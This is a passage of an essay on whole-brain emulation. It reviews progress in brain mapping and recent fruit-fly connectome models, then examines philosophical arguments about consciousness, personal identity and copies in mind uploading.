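# Emulated Minds: Personal Identity, Copying, Ownership and Safety

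## What is an emulated mind, and how close is one?

An emulated mind is a human mind that runs as software, built from a detailed scan of one person's brain. None exists yet. The idea relies on functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how the parts of a system interact rather than on what the system is made of. If functionalism is true, a computer that reproduced how someone's brain works closely enough would have that person's memories and desires. People also disagree about whether it would be conscious or be the same person.

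Neuroscientists call the procedure whole-brain emulation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute set out a technical roadmap for it in 2008, when the subject was almost entirely theoretical. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed what had changed since then. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating brains.

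### Emulation and simulation

Following the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between "simulation" and "emulation", which many people use interchangeably. A simulation produces the same outputs as the system it models when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it may produce them in a different way. An emulation produces them by running the same internal causal processes as the original, at some chosen level of detail, so it behaves as the original does for the same reasons.

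Their example is a language model trained on everything a person wrote in a diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the writer never recorded, it would most likely produce a plausible invention. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than anyone would need to reconstruct the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. More text would improve the imitation but would not turn it into an emulation.

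Most of the difficulty is in choosing the level of detail. A modeller can treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs, or as a branching structure with many kinds of ion channel. The model can include or leave out hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that shift whole circuits from one state to another. Nobody knows which of these details a faithful emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as an empirical question. They judge whether a model has the right kind of machinery to count as an emulation separately from how well it predicts its brain, since it can have the machinery and still predict badly. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

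### From a brain to a running program

Making an emulation would take three kinds of work. The first is recording the brain's activity while the animal or person is alive. Ideally, researchers also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and see what happens. The recordings help set the model's parameters, such as how strongly one neuron drives another, and modellers later check the finished emulation against them.

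The next step is to map the wiring. Technicians chemically preserve the dead brain, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the contacts where one neuron passes signals to another). Finally, the modellers give each neuron in the map its equations, run the model and connect it to a robotic or virtual body, so that the model's output changes its sensory input.

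Slicing a brain destroys it, so current methods lead only to destructive uploading, which destroys the brain while scanning it and runs the result as software. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original, the biological human who was scanned, alive alongside the emulation. Hospital methods such as fMRI and EEG leave the patient alive but cannot resolve single neurons or single spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal. In gradual uploading, surgeons would replace the brain with artificial parts piece by piece until nothing biological remained. This would require implants that can take over from living tissue while the person goes on thinking.

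Because an emulation is software, it can be copied. A copy is any further running instance made from the same scan or from an existing emulation. Copies can be "the same" in two senses. Qualitative identity means being exactly alike, as two new paperbacks of the same edition very nearly are. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. On the ordinary view, a man of seventy is numerically identical to the boy he was at seven, but qualitatively very different from him. An emulation started while the original person was still alive might briefly match that person in every mental respect, but the two would not be numerically identical.

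Lawyers also distinguish persons from things. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, including companies as well as human beings. A thing has no rights, and legal persons can own, sell or destroy it. An emulation would consist of files on a machine, and both files and machines are things. But an emulation might be able to ask its host, the company or person controlling the machine, not to switch it off.

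### What researchers can record and map

Nobody has yet recorded a whole brain at work. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had captured more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving individual neurons and spikes. The nearest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the 302 neurons in the tiny worm *C. elegans*. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow, typically takes 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to catch individual spikes in many types of neuron. Recordings last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head clamped. In mice the limit is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Instruments gather such data about a hundred times faster than in 2008, but in mammals the remaining obstacles are physical, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording to stay extremely hard for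 the foreseeable future.

Mapping has gone much better, mainly because dead tissue doesn't move and can be imaged slowly. By the same date researchers had complete wiring maps of several worms and of adult fruit flies. They had also imaged several larval zebrafish brains in enough detail to see synapses. Automatic tracing of those brains was finished, and human proofreading was under way. The cost per reconstructed neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price a human brain, with some 86 billion neurons, would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of larval zebrafish. The biggest piece of human brain in the 2025 tally is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain. It contains some 16,000 identified cells,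 and people had fully proofread 104 of its neurons. Images of an entire human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

Computing power is the smaller obstacle. Simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about as many operations per second as one high-end graphics processor can deliver, but it needs several times more memory than any single graphics processor had in 2025.

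A cheaper connectome would not be enough by itself to emulate a brain, as Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*. Electron microscopy shows where synapses are and how big they are, but little of their chemistry, and two synapses that look alike can behave differently. How strongly a signal affects the receiving cell depends on the receptors at the synapse, the density of ion channels along the cell's branches and the brain's chemical state at the time, which a still image cannot show. Recordings of neural activity are not enough to determine these hidden properties either, because many different combinations of them can produce the same activity.

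Kording and colleagues propose to train a machine-learning system that translates molecularly labelled images into working parameters, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. Training it would require many tissue samples with both recorded responses and detailed molecular images, and no such paired data currently exist. They suggest testing the the approach first on the retina, because its inputs and outputs are well understood, and they accept that if the translation fails there, the programme fails. A human emulation would depend almost entirely on this translation. If nobody can record more than a tiny fraction of a living human brain, the parameters have to come from images taken after death.

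### The fruit fly in 2026

Much of the recent excitement about emulation concerns the fruit fly, and most of it comes from a brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Each neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, continuously loses some of the total, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron has the same properties. Shiu's team set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses and multiplying by one constant, which they found by trial and error. Although the model is crude, stimulating its sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that helps a fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

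In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, attached this model to a virtual body. Shiu is Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of Zanichelli and colleagues' report. A video showed the virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, and eating. The Decoder reported the announcement under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

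The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, into activity in the matching sensory neurons and updates the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which run from the brain down to the body, and turns it into simple commands for turning, speeding up, grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate the walking of real flies, move the legs. A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon uses only a few and set the strength of each one's effect on the body by hand. The model also receives visual signals, but they barely alter what the fly does, and Eon describes them as somewhat "decorative".

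Eon also lists what is "largely missing" from the model: internal state, hormonal changes, plasticity and learning. A real fly's reaction to sugar depends on its hunger and its past, but nothing that happens to the virtual fly has a lasting effect on its brain, so it cannot form memories. The model includes most of the fly's neurons but leaves out most of the causal processes inside and between them. Eon says the model has about 140,000 neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) puts the count at 127,400, which is still 91% of the fly brain and enough to pass the test for "whole brain".

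Within two weeks, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) published a criticism, *The digital sphinx*. They attached the 302-neuron wiring of the worm to a virtual fly body and connected the body's 148 sensors at random to the worm's sensory neurons. Then they used deep reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training against a score) to teach a separate network to convert the worm's motor activity into leg movements. The result walks very much like a fly, although worms have no legs and the authors call the construction "biologically meaningless". All the learning happened in the added network, and the authors think a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's. The journal *eLife*, in its assessment, called the evidence for the basic claim solid and asked for more extensive analyses.

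How much this counts against Eon is less clear than the timing suggests. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network might make that body walk, and that Eon had not published enough for anyone to tell. Shiu partly agreed, conceding that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". According to the article, Eon used deep reinforcement learning, while the company's own account mentions controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. In either case, the connectome contributes little to the fly's gait.

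The natural control is to scramble the wiring and see whether the behaviour survives. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran it in October, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a map of the 172,433 neurons in one female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the parameters of Shiu's model and trained nothing. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine walled arenas for 32 odour sources. They reached 95% of the sources with the measured wiring, and 18% when it was shuffled so that each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but got different partners. They reached 2% when the researchers switched off the senses and replayed the intact fly's leg commands. Compared with a video, this is far better evidence that the wiring itself contributes to behaviour, although a fixed rule written by the researchers still turned motor-neuron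 activity into steps.

Minnick and colleagues also gave their simulated fly a kind of memory. In living flies, dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells. When they added this rule to the model, the fly began to avoid an odour it had been approaching. Eon's model lacks memory, but not every fly model does. In the network as mapped, however, an odour activated 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and training on one odour weakened the response to another just as much. Learning became specific to the trained odour only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its mapped strength.

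Other failures in the same paper also come from the missing chemistry. A large cell that quiets the mushroom body in living flies excites it in the model, because the software that predicts transmitters from images chose the wrong one for that cell. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive its muscle neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. Of 15 pathways with a known function, seven passed tests whose criteria the team had written down in advance.

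Brain maps keep improving. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, maps the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, still joined through an intact neck. Researchers can therefore follow a signal from the eye to the leg within one animal. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

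Within two weeks, people online had connected the map to Doom, Minecraft and a robot. Mineault reviewed the demonstrations with available code, found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies." The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber was overtrained on a single track and made little use of its visual input.

Even a perfect emulation of a fly would not show whether a person's memories can be recovered from a brain scan. Mineault points out that fly brains differ little from one animal to the next and that inborn wiring accounts for most of what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. Everything the fly models do is either instinct or something researchers trained into them afterwards. None has recovered a memory that the scanned fly acquired during its lifetime, which is the kind of memory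 that emulating a person is meant to preserve.

### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey asking neuroscientists whether such memories remain readable in the structure of a dead brain. Between August and October 2024, the team emailed two groups: researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and contributors to COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 312 responses, 33 of them from the engram group, and 230 people finished the questionnaire. The response rates were low, at 12.1% and 7.3%. People enthusiastic about emulation may have been more likely to answer, though the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving people for possible revival.

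The questions were about a hypothetical animal brain, perfectly preserved by chemical fixation followed by deep cold. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would still hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Few people may have held that view, since the answers clustered near 10% and 75%. The engram specialists gave a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few specialists that the gap could be due to chance.

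The median estimate for a whole emulation that accurately reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded the activity of the original brain's cells beforehand. Present instruments can't make that second kind of recording in humans, so 40% is the relevant estimate for people, and even that is conditional on perfect preservation.

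Respondents agreed more about how the brain stores memories than about whether anyone could read them from it. 70.5% accepted that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. Only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the brain, including its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed to read a memory, 46.5% chose measurements of changing neural activity, which stops at death.

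The median forecast for the first human emulation was 2125, with a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. These figures predate the fly work of 2026 and are coarse, because respondents had to pick from a short list of years. The median was 2065 for a mouse and 2045 for the worm, which has 302 neurons and a wiring diagram published in 1986.

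## Would a person survive being scanned and run as software?

Suppose the median forecast in that survey is correct, and around 2125 a computer starts running an emulation that remembers its original's childhood and answers to the original's name. The original died before technicians sliced up the brain. The emulation may be the same person, or it may be a new person with the dead person's memories.

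In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether the emulation would be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, from the question of whether it would be the same person as the original. There would be little point in surviving as an emulation that had no experiences, but one that did have them might still be a different person.

### Would the emulation be conscious?

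Functionalists think a person would survive if the emulation were good enough, because silicon could in principle do what neurons do. Others hold that consciousness is biological and that no ordinary machine could have it. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He points out that nobody can explain how neurons give rise to experience or how a chip could, and he knows of no difference in principle that would favour neurons.

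Chalmers's main argument is a thought experiment about replacing a brain bit by bit. A tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns how it responds to its inputs, and takes over its job. The surrounding neurons still receive exactly the signals they would have received anyway. Other devices do the same until nothing biological is left. Because each device does what its neuron did, the person behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that they are conscious. Chalmers sees three things that could happen to their experience along the way.

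Experience might vanish suddenly when one particular part is replaced. Chalmers says that part could instead be replaced in ten smaller steps. Experience would then either fade over those steps or vanish at one of them, which could be divided again. Anyone who insists on sudden loss ends up claiming that a single neuron, or a tiny part of one, makes the difference between full conscious experience and none.

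Experience might instead fade gradually. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white, or hear but not see. Their behaviour would be unchanged, so they would still describe the red of a tomato and, as far as anyone could tell, believe what they said. They would be conscious and thinking clearly, but hugely wrong about their current experience. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe and concludes that experience most likely stays the same from the first replacement to the last.

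If he is right, consciousness is an "organizational invariant", a property that any two systems with the same causal organisation share. Being a computer is one such property, since a computer simulated on another computer really computes. Wetness depends on more than causal organisation, so a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

All of this assumes that a device can duplicate a neuron's behaviour perfectly, as Chalmers acknowledges. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth says it probably can't. He argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their own metabolism, so a device that copied their firing would need something like a metabolism too. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes straight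 through cell membranes, and a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for general readers, Seth concludes that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle".

This weakens the argument without refuting it, and Seth himself says that such points don't disprove functionalism. Chalmers only claims that a perfect duplicate would be conscious, and nobody is going to build one. Like the fly models, the first human emulations would surely leave out some of the brain's chemistry. If the replacement parts differ even a little from the originals, the person's beliefs and behaviour may change along with their experience, which would remove the strange mismatch that made fading so implausible, so we can't use Chalmers's argument to work out how much error is safe.

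A functionalist can reply that neurons are noisy and die all the time without anyone losing consciousness, so a replacement need not be perfect. Modellers could also add nitric oxide and metabolism to the emulation. Seth suspects that anyone who needs that much biological detail has already given up the idea that computation is what matters. That doesn't quite follow, since modellers might include everything because they don't know what they can leave out. His stronger point is that a model of digestion digests nothing. A brain model, however detailed, would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet, but he thinks a simulated brain would be conscious because of the replacement argument. Seth rejects that argument because he thinks the replacement is impossible, so they disagree about whether anything except a neuron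 can do everything a neuron does.

Seth also discusses an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who thinks the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on biology, experience would change as the neurons were replaced, and people don't always notice when their experience changes. People do miss changes in a scene, but that is a much smaller mistake than going blind without noticing and continuing to describe the view. Block's objection still exposes a weakness in the argument, because Chalmers has set up the case so that the person will report no change whatever happens to their experience. Those reports therefore can't be evidence that the experience survived.

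The positive case for biology is less developed. Seth suggests that experience arises from the brain's constant predictions about the body it has to keep alive. He admits that he has no conclusive argument, that his view is a minority one, and that machines more like living things would be better candidates for consciousness. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them, being made of silicon would not rule out consciousness.

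### Why a conscious emulation might be someone else

Even if functionalists are right and an emulation would be conscious in just the way the original was, it wouldn't follow that the original person had survived. Chalmers asks his readers to imagine a twin who is the same as you molecule for molecule. The twin's brain has the same organisation as yours, and the twin has the same kind of experiences. But if someone kills you and spares the twin, you die. You and the twin are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct, so having the same organisation can't be enough to make someone the same person. An emulation preserves a brain's organisation, but something more must be true for it to be the person whose brain was scanned.

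The emulation's memories came from a scan of the original's brain, whereas the twin's memories did not come from yours. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters, because they disagree about what keeps a person in existence from one day to the next.

Psychological theorists say a person survives through psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person at different times. John Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the prince's memories with it, and most readers agree that the prince is now in the cobbler's body. The chains have to overlap because memory alone has too many gaps. A man of eighty may remember nothing of his childhood, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being ten.

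Weber explains in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that whether a person can survive destructive uploading on this theory depends on how earlier mental states must cause later ones. On the "wide" version, any cause will do, so a person can survive through a scan and a computer as well as through a brain. On the "narrow" version, the same mental hardware has to keep working and produce the later states from the earlier ones. Destructive uploading destroys that hardware, so the person dies. Weber thinks the narrow version is the closest to a standard view, which is a problem for people who assume that psychological theories favour uploading.

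Biological theorists say that a person is a living organism, or perhaps a brain, and survives only as long as that organism or brain does. Olson makes the clearest biological case against uploading in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, a critique of the movement that hopes to free people from their biological limits. He says that a material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once, and that sending information can't move it anywhere. The organism stays where it was scanned, whatever the scanner does to it, and no one could truthfully say that a computer was once an embryo. The same objection applies if we are brains, since a brain can't be sent as data any more than a kidney can.

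Other philosophers think that identity is a further fact beyond all the physical and psychological ones, such as having a particular soul. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb defends a similar view without appealing to religion. He imagines a cable that fills your mind with exactly what he is seeing and feeling. You would still be you, and the experience would be yours. He cares about whether any future experiences will be his in that sense, but nobody knows what makes an experience his. He thinks the question of whether he would survive has a definite answer but that there is no way to find it out, because the emulation would remember his life and insist that it was him either way. He would still advise a dying patient to be uploaded, because the patient has nothing to lose.

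*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* turns this disagreement into a problem for anyone who wants to be uploaded. Personal survival matters in the way most people think it does only if identity is a further fact, but the usual reasons for thinking uploading would work assume that identity is just the continuation of certain patterns. People who want to upload in order to survive therefore rely on two rival theories, one to explain why survival matters and the other to explain how uploading would achieve it. One way to avoid the dilemma is to stop caring about survival of that kind. In *She won't be me*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore says that each moment of consciousness brings a new, short-lived self, even in ordinary life. If that is right, people have no lasting self that scanning could destroy.

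### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers is more sympathetic to psychological theories than to biological ones, but he isn't sure. He gives one argument that destructive uploading is death and another that it is survival.

The argument that uploading kills the person begins with a hypothetical case of nondestructive uploading. Yesterday a machine scanned Dave without harming him and started an emulation of him. Today there are two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the old body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer.

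1. After nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the scan is nondestructive, he is not Dave when it is destructive.
3. So after destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The opening premise sounds like common sense. BioDave would expect to go home to Dave's house and friends, and he would think of DigiDave as a copy. Saying that DigiDave is also Dave creates a logical problem. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, they are the same person as each other, even though they are now in different places and thinking different things. Chalmers thinks the optimist should treat the case as fission, in which one person has two equally good successors, and say that Dave survives in both without being identical to either.

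Anyone who rejects the other premise has to explain why destroying Dave's brain should change who DigiDave is, since the scanner records the same information and the computer runs the same program either way. Some philosophers accept that it does, saying that a person is whichever candidate continues them most closely, so DigiDave counts as Dave once BioDave is gone. Chalmers notes that many people will find it unacceptable for their survival to depend on what happens to somebody else, and it does seem odd that an event in another room could turn DigiDave into Dave.

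The argument is strong against anyone who thinks survival requires strict identity, but weaker against those who think a person could survive without it.

### One per cent a month

The argument for survival uses gradual uploading. Each month surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that works the same way, and after 100 months the brain is entirely silicon. Chalmers calls the result Dave100 and assumes that consciousness continues throughout.

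1. Each month's replacement leaves the same person in place.
2. If each month's replacement leaves the same person in place, Dave100 is Dave.
3. So Dave100 is Dave.

The conditional premise relies only on the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c, so a critic has to identify a month in which Dave died. Chalmers would then repeat the argument for that month in smaller steps, down to single neurons. A critic who still disagrees has to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person, in which case the neuron deaths that occur in everyone's brain might kill people too.

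The critic can object that this looks like a slippery slope. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but it doesn't follow that the last grain is a heap. Perhaps there is no fact about whether Dave50 is Dave, or survival comes in degrees and Dave gradually ceases to exist over the eight years. Chalmers allows that this reply is possible, but he asks why anyone should believe that Dave is gradually ceasing to exist, since ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years and nobody thinks that this slowly kills us.

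His comparison with ordinary turnover is weaker than it looks, because turnover replaces living matter with more living matter, whereas each of Dave's operations leaves him with less living brain. For someone who thinks a person is a living brain, that loss is what matters. Weber points out that on the standard biological view, which takes a person to be an organism, the brain is just one organ, so an animal could survive having its brain replaced with silicon much as it survives a new hip. But the survivor would be a human being with an artificial brain, and he would still die when his body did.

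Chalmers adds a version that doesn't depend on counting parts. In it, the replacement takes a few hours and Dave is awake the whole time. No single swap is big enough to interrupt his consciousness, so it continues from each moment to the next, and therefore from beginning to end. If this single stream of consciousness never breaks, it is hard to believe that Dave has died. Blackmore would deny that there is any such stream. I suspect most other people would find this more persuasive than the arithmetic about percentages, because it describes what survival would be like for Dave.

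So far the conclusion covers only gradual uploading. To reach the kind that destroys the brain in one go, Chalmers needs another argument:

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

Chalmers extends his argument from gradual to instant uploading by speeding up the replacement of neurons. If a person survives when it takes a hundred months, they should also survive when it takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, every neuron is replaced at once. Chalmers concedes that near the limit, so much of the brain is replaced at each step that the stream of consciousness may no longer be continuous. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. On this view Dave, the person in his example, survives the change from a biological brain to a silicon one because a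 series of working hybrids connects them, and instant uploading has no hybrids.

People already think this way about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one over many years. It is natural to call the result the same ship and a duplicate built from scratch a new one. Chalmers doubts that the ship can settle much, because whether it is "the same ship" may be a question about how to use words, and whether Dave is dead does not seem to be. He is fairly confident that gradual uploading is survival, but he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading, the only kind that present techniques lead towards.

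### Is slow replacement really safer?

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, think Chalmers's caution is misplaced. They compare gradual replacement with "scan-and-copy", a form of destructive uploading in which technicians use the scan to build an artificial brain. To keep the comparison fair, they assume that both methods work perfectly and produce the same object, down to the last atom. They argue that either both methods preserve the person or neither does.

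Wiley and Koene connect gradual replacement to scan-and-copy through instant replacement, in which billions of artificial neurons sit beside the real ones and all take over at once. This differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. Even in instant replacement, an artificial neuron can't occupy the same place as the cell it replaces, so each neuron's function moves some 10 to 100 microns. If moving it microns is safe but moving it across the room is fatal, survival must either stop at some distance or gradually give way to the creation of someone new as the distance grows. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd and conclude that distance is irrelevant.

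They apply the same reasoning to the speed of replacement. Replacing a brain in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in a day means replacing about a million every second. They see no speed at which a safe procedure would plausibly become deadly, so they conclude that slow replacement is equivalent to instant replacement, which is equivalent to scan-and-copy.

The argument about distance is the stronger of the two. It is hard to see why being built in the next room should make an emulation any less you. But Wiley and Koene overstate the argument when they add up all the tiny jumps to get hundreds or thousands of kilometres, because small movements by different things don't add up to a distance that any one of them has travelled.

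They expect critics to raise the paradox of the heap, and they reply that uploading is a different case. Everyone agrees that a heap of sand differs from a single grain, and the puzzle is where the change happens. With uploading, people disagree about whether the two ends of the process differ at all. This is a fair reply to the charge of denying something obvious, but it doesn't show that the ends are the same. A series of small steps can produce a real difference even if not everyone accepts that it exists.

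The identical end product doesn't show much either. If a machine accidentally assembled an exact duplicate of Dave100 on a planet where no one had heard of Dave, the duplicate wouldn't be Dave, so how something came about must matter to some extent.

Weber replies that we treat the speed of replacement as relevant for ordinary objects. A car that gets a new part at every service is still the same car, but if the garage scraps it overnight and builds the same model from new parts, the owner has a different car. Weber explains this by "immanent causation", in which a lasting object causes its own later states from within. New parts can contribute to this only after they have had time to become working parts of the object.

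He illustrates the idea with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97 parts are old after ten units. If five are replaced per unit, 85 are old, and if ten are replaced, 70 are old. If all the parts are replaced at once, no old parts are left to cause anything, and the object has been exchanged for another. On this account, the speed of replacement matters because it affects how much of the object's future comes from the object itself.

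Nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would need before it counted as an established part of a brain. Weber says it becomes one by taking an active part in the brain's work. If a few minutes of activity were enough, replacing a brain over a day would be gradual in the relevant sense, even at a million neurons a second.

Weber has found a real difference between the procedures, so it isn't irrational to accept one and refuse the other. He still has to show that the difference matters to persons as it does to cars. His argument assumes that a person survives only if their mental hardware does. This is the narrow psychological view, which anyone who holds the wide view will reject. He also has to accept that somewhere between slow and instant procedures there is either a sharp cutoff or a range of cases in which it is unclear whether the person has survived. He accepts this because we already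 live with the same vagueness about trees and cars, but it is harder to live with when the borderline case is oneself.

### Novels, paintings and minds

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, questions whether sending information could ever move a person. As a child, he couldn't understand how his father's fax machine sent a piece of paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. The machine sent only instructions for marking another sheet in the same way. Uploading a file works like this too, and so would uploading a mind. If the information in my brain goes to a computer, I go with it only if I am that information and not the thing that stores it.

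Goldwater compares a novelist and a painter who want their work to last. The novelist can be content if every existing copy of her book burns, as long as someone has made another, because any copy is as good as any other. The painter whose canvas burns will not be consoled by a perfect reproduction. In Goldwater's view, this is because a novel is an abstract object, which can exist in many copies at once, while a painting is a particular physical thing. Only abstract objects can survive by copying, so a mind can be uploaded only if it is like a novel, and on nearly all theories of identity it is more like a painting.

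To "transfer" a memory might mean moving the thing that holds it, like posting a letter, or reproducing its content somewhere else, like faxing one. In Locke's thought experiment, the prince's soul moves into the cobbler's body and takes the prince's memories with it. Even if we are willing to say that the prince has moved, we can't infer whether he would have moved if his memories had only been reproduced in the cobbler.

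Goldwater then rejects Chalmers's claim that if Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading. In Goldwater's view, the two processes share only a name. Gradual uploading replaces parts within one object, like replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre, which may leave you with the same sheet. Instant uploading sends information from one object to another, like a fax. If Dave survived gradual uploading, he would be a cyborg, and he would have no reason to think that he could survive instant uploading.

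Weber calls this a verbal point, and it partly is. If Dave survives his operations, it makes no difference to him whether we call them "uploading". But Goldwater has also noticed a real gap in Chalmers's argument. When Chalmers speeds up the replacement, all the parts of Dave's brain end up being replaced at once, inside his head, whereas DigiDave is an emulation on a computer somewhere else. Speed alone doesn't show that Dave would survive the move to that computer, so a defender of Chalmers has to add something like Wiley and Koene's argument about distance.

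A defender can also argue that gradual uploading need not stay inside the skull. In the version Chalmers describes, the devices may transfer each neuron's processing by radio to a computer, until the computer does all of it. Olson discusses a similar case. Dave's thinking would happen partly in his head and partly in a machine across the room for a while, and by the end it would all happen in the machine. Information has crossed the boundary of his body, but nobody made a finished copy and switched it on, so Goldwater's comparison with a fax machine doesn't apply. Goldwater could reply that the computer is a new part of Dave, but then a person can leave his biological brain behind by having his parts replaced, which is what most people wanted from uploading.

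It is also doubtful that only abstract things can move without their matter. Wiley and Koene mention waves. A wave is as particular and physical as a painting, yet it crosses a lake while the water stays roughly in place. If a mind is a process in the brain, it might be more like a wave than a painting. The comparison supports gradual uploading more than scan-and-copy, however, because a wave crosses a lake by passing through all the water in between.

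Goldwater himself suggests another answer, accepting that minds are abstract. That would deal with a puzzle of Olson's in which the British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of the philosopher's brain and wants to question a replica, to spare the real man the ordeal. The Austrian society has the same scan and wants the real man back. Olson points out that the two societies would have to do exactly the same thing, so nothing would distinguish reviving Wittgenstein from making a replica of him. If Wittgenstein is abstract, as a novel is, this stops being a problem, because both machines would contain him, just as two volumes can contain *Moby-Dick*.

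The problem with this view is that people change and act, and abstract objects such as numbers and patterns don't seem to. Goldwater replies that an author can revise a novel itself, not merely one copy of it, and that the physical things that embody a mind could act for it. I find the second reply hard to accept for thinking and feeling. If the body or the computer does the feeling, then the thing that feels is a physical object, and Goldwater says physical objects can't be uploaded. He doesn't claim to have solved this. He concludes that if no one can work out how a mind could exist in several bodies at once, then mind uploading is impossible. That wouldn't rule out gradual replacement, which he doesn't count as uploading.

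## If there are several copies, which one is the original person?

Goldwater doubted that one mind could exist in several bodies at once. Emulation would raise that question routinely, because technicians who can start one emulation from a scan can start two, and a nondestructive scan also leaves the scanned person alive.

Suppose technicians scan a woman named Ruth on Monday without harming her, and on Tuesday they start an emulation from the scan. On Friday the original dies of heart disease, and the emulation keeps running. Assume the emulation is conscious and faithful to the scan, so the only open question is who it is. "The original" here means the woman who was scanned, and the term leaves open whether she alone is Ruth.

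### The logical problem

Someone who hopes to upload might like to say that both of them are Ruth. The argument against this is short.

1. The original on Wednesday is numerically identical to Ruth on Monday.
2. The emulation on Wednesday is numerically identical to Ruth on Monday.
3. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other.
4. So the original is identical to the emulation.
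5. But the original dies on Friday and the emulation doesn't, and nothing can both die and not die on the same day.

Either one of the first two premises is false, or there is something wrong with the way they describe Monday.

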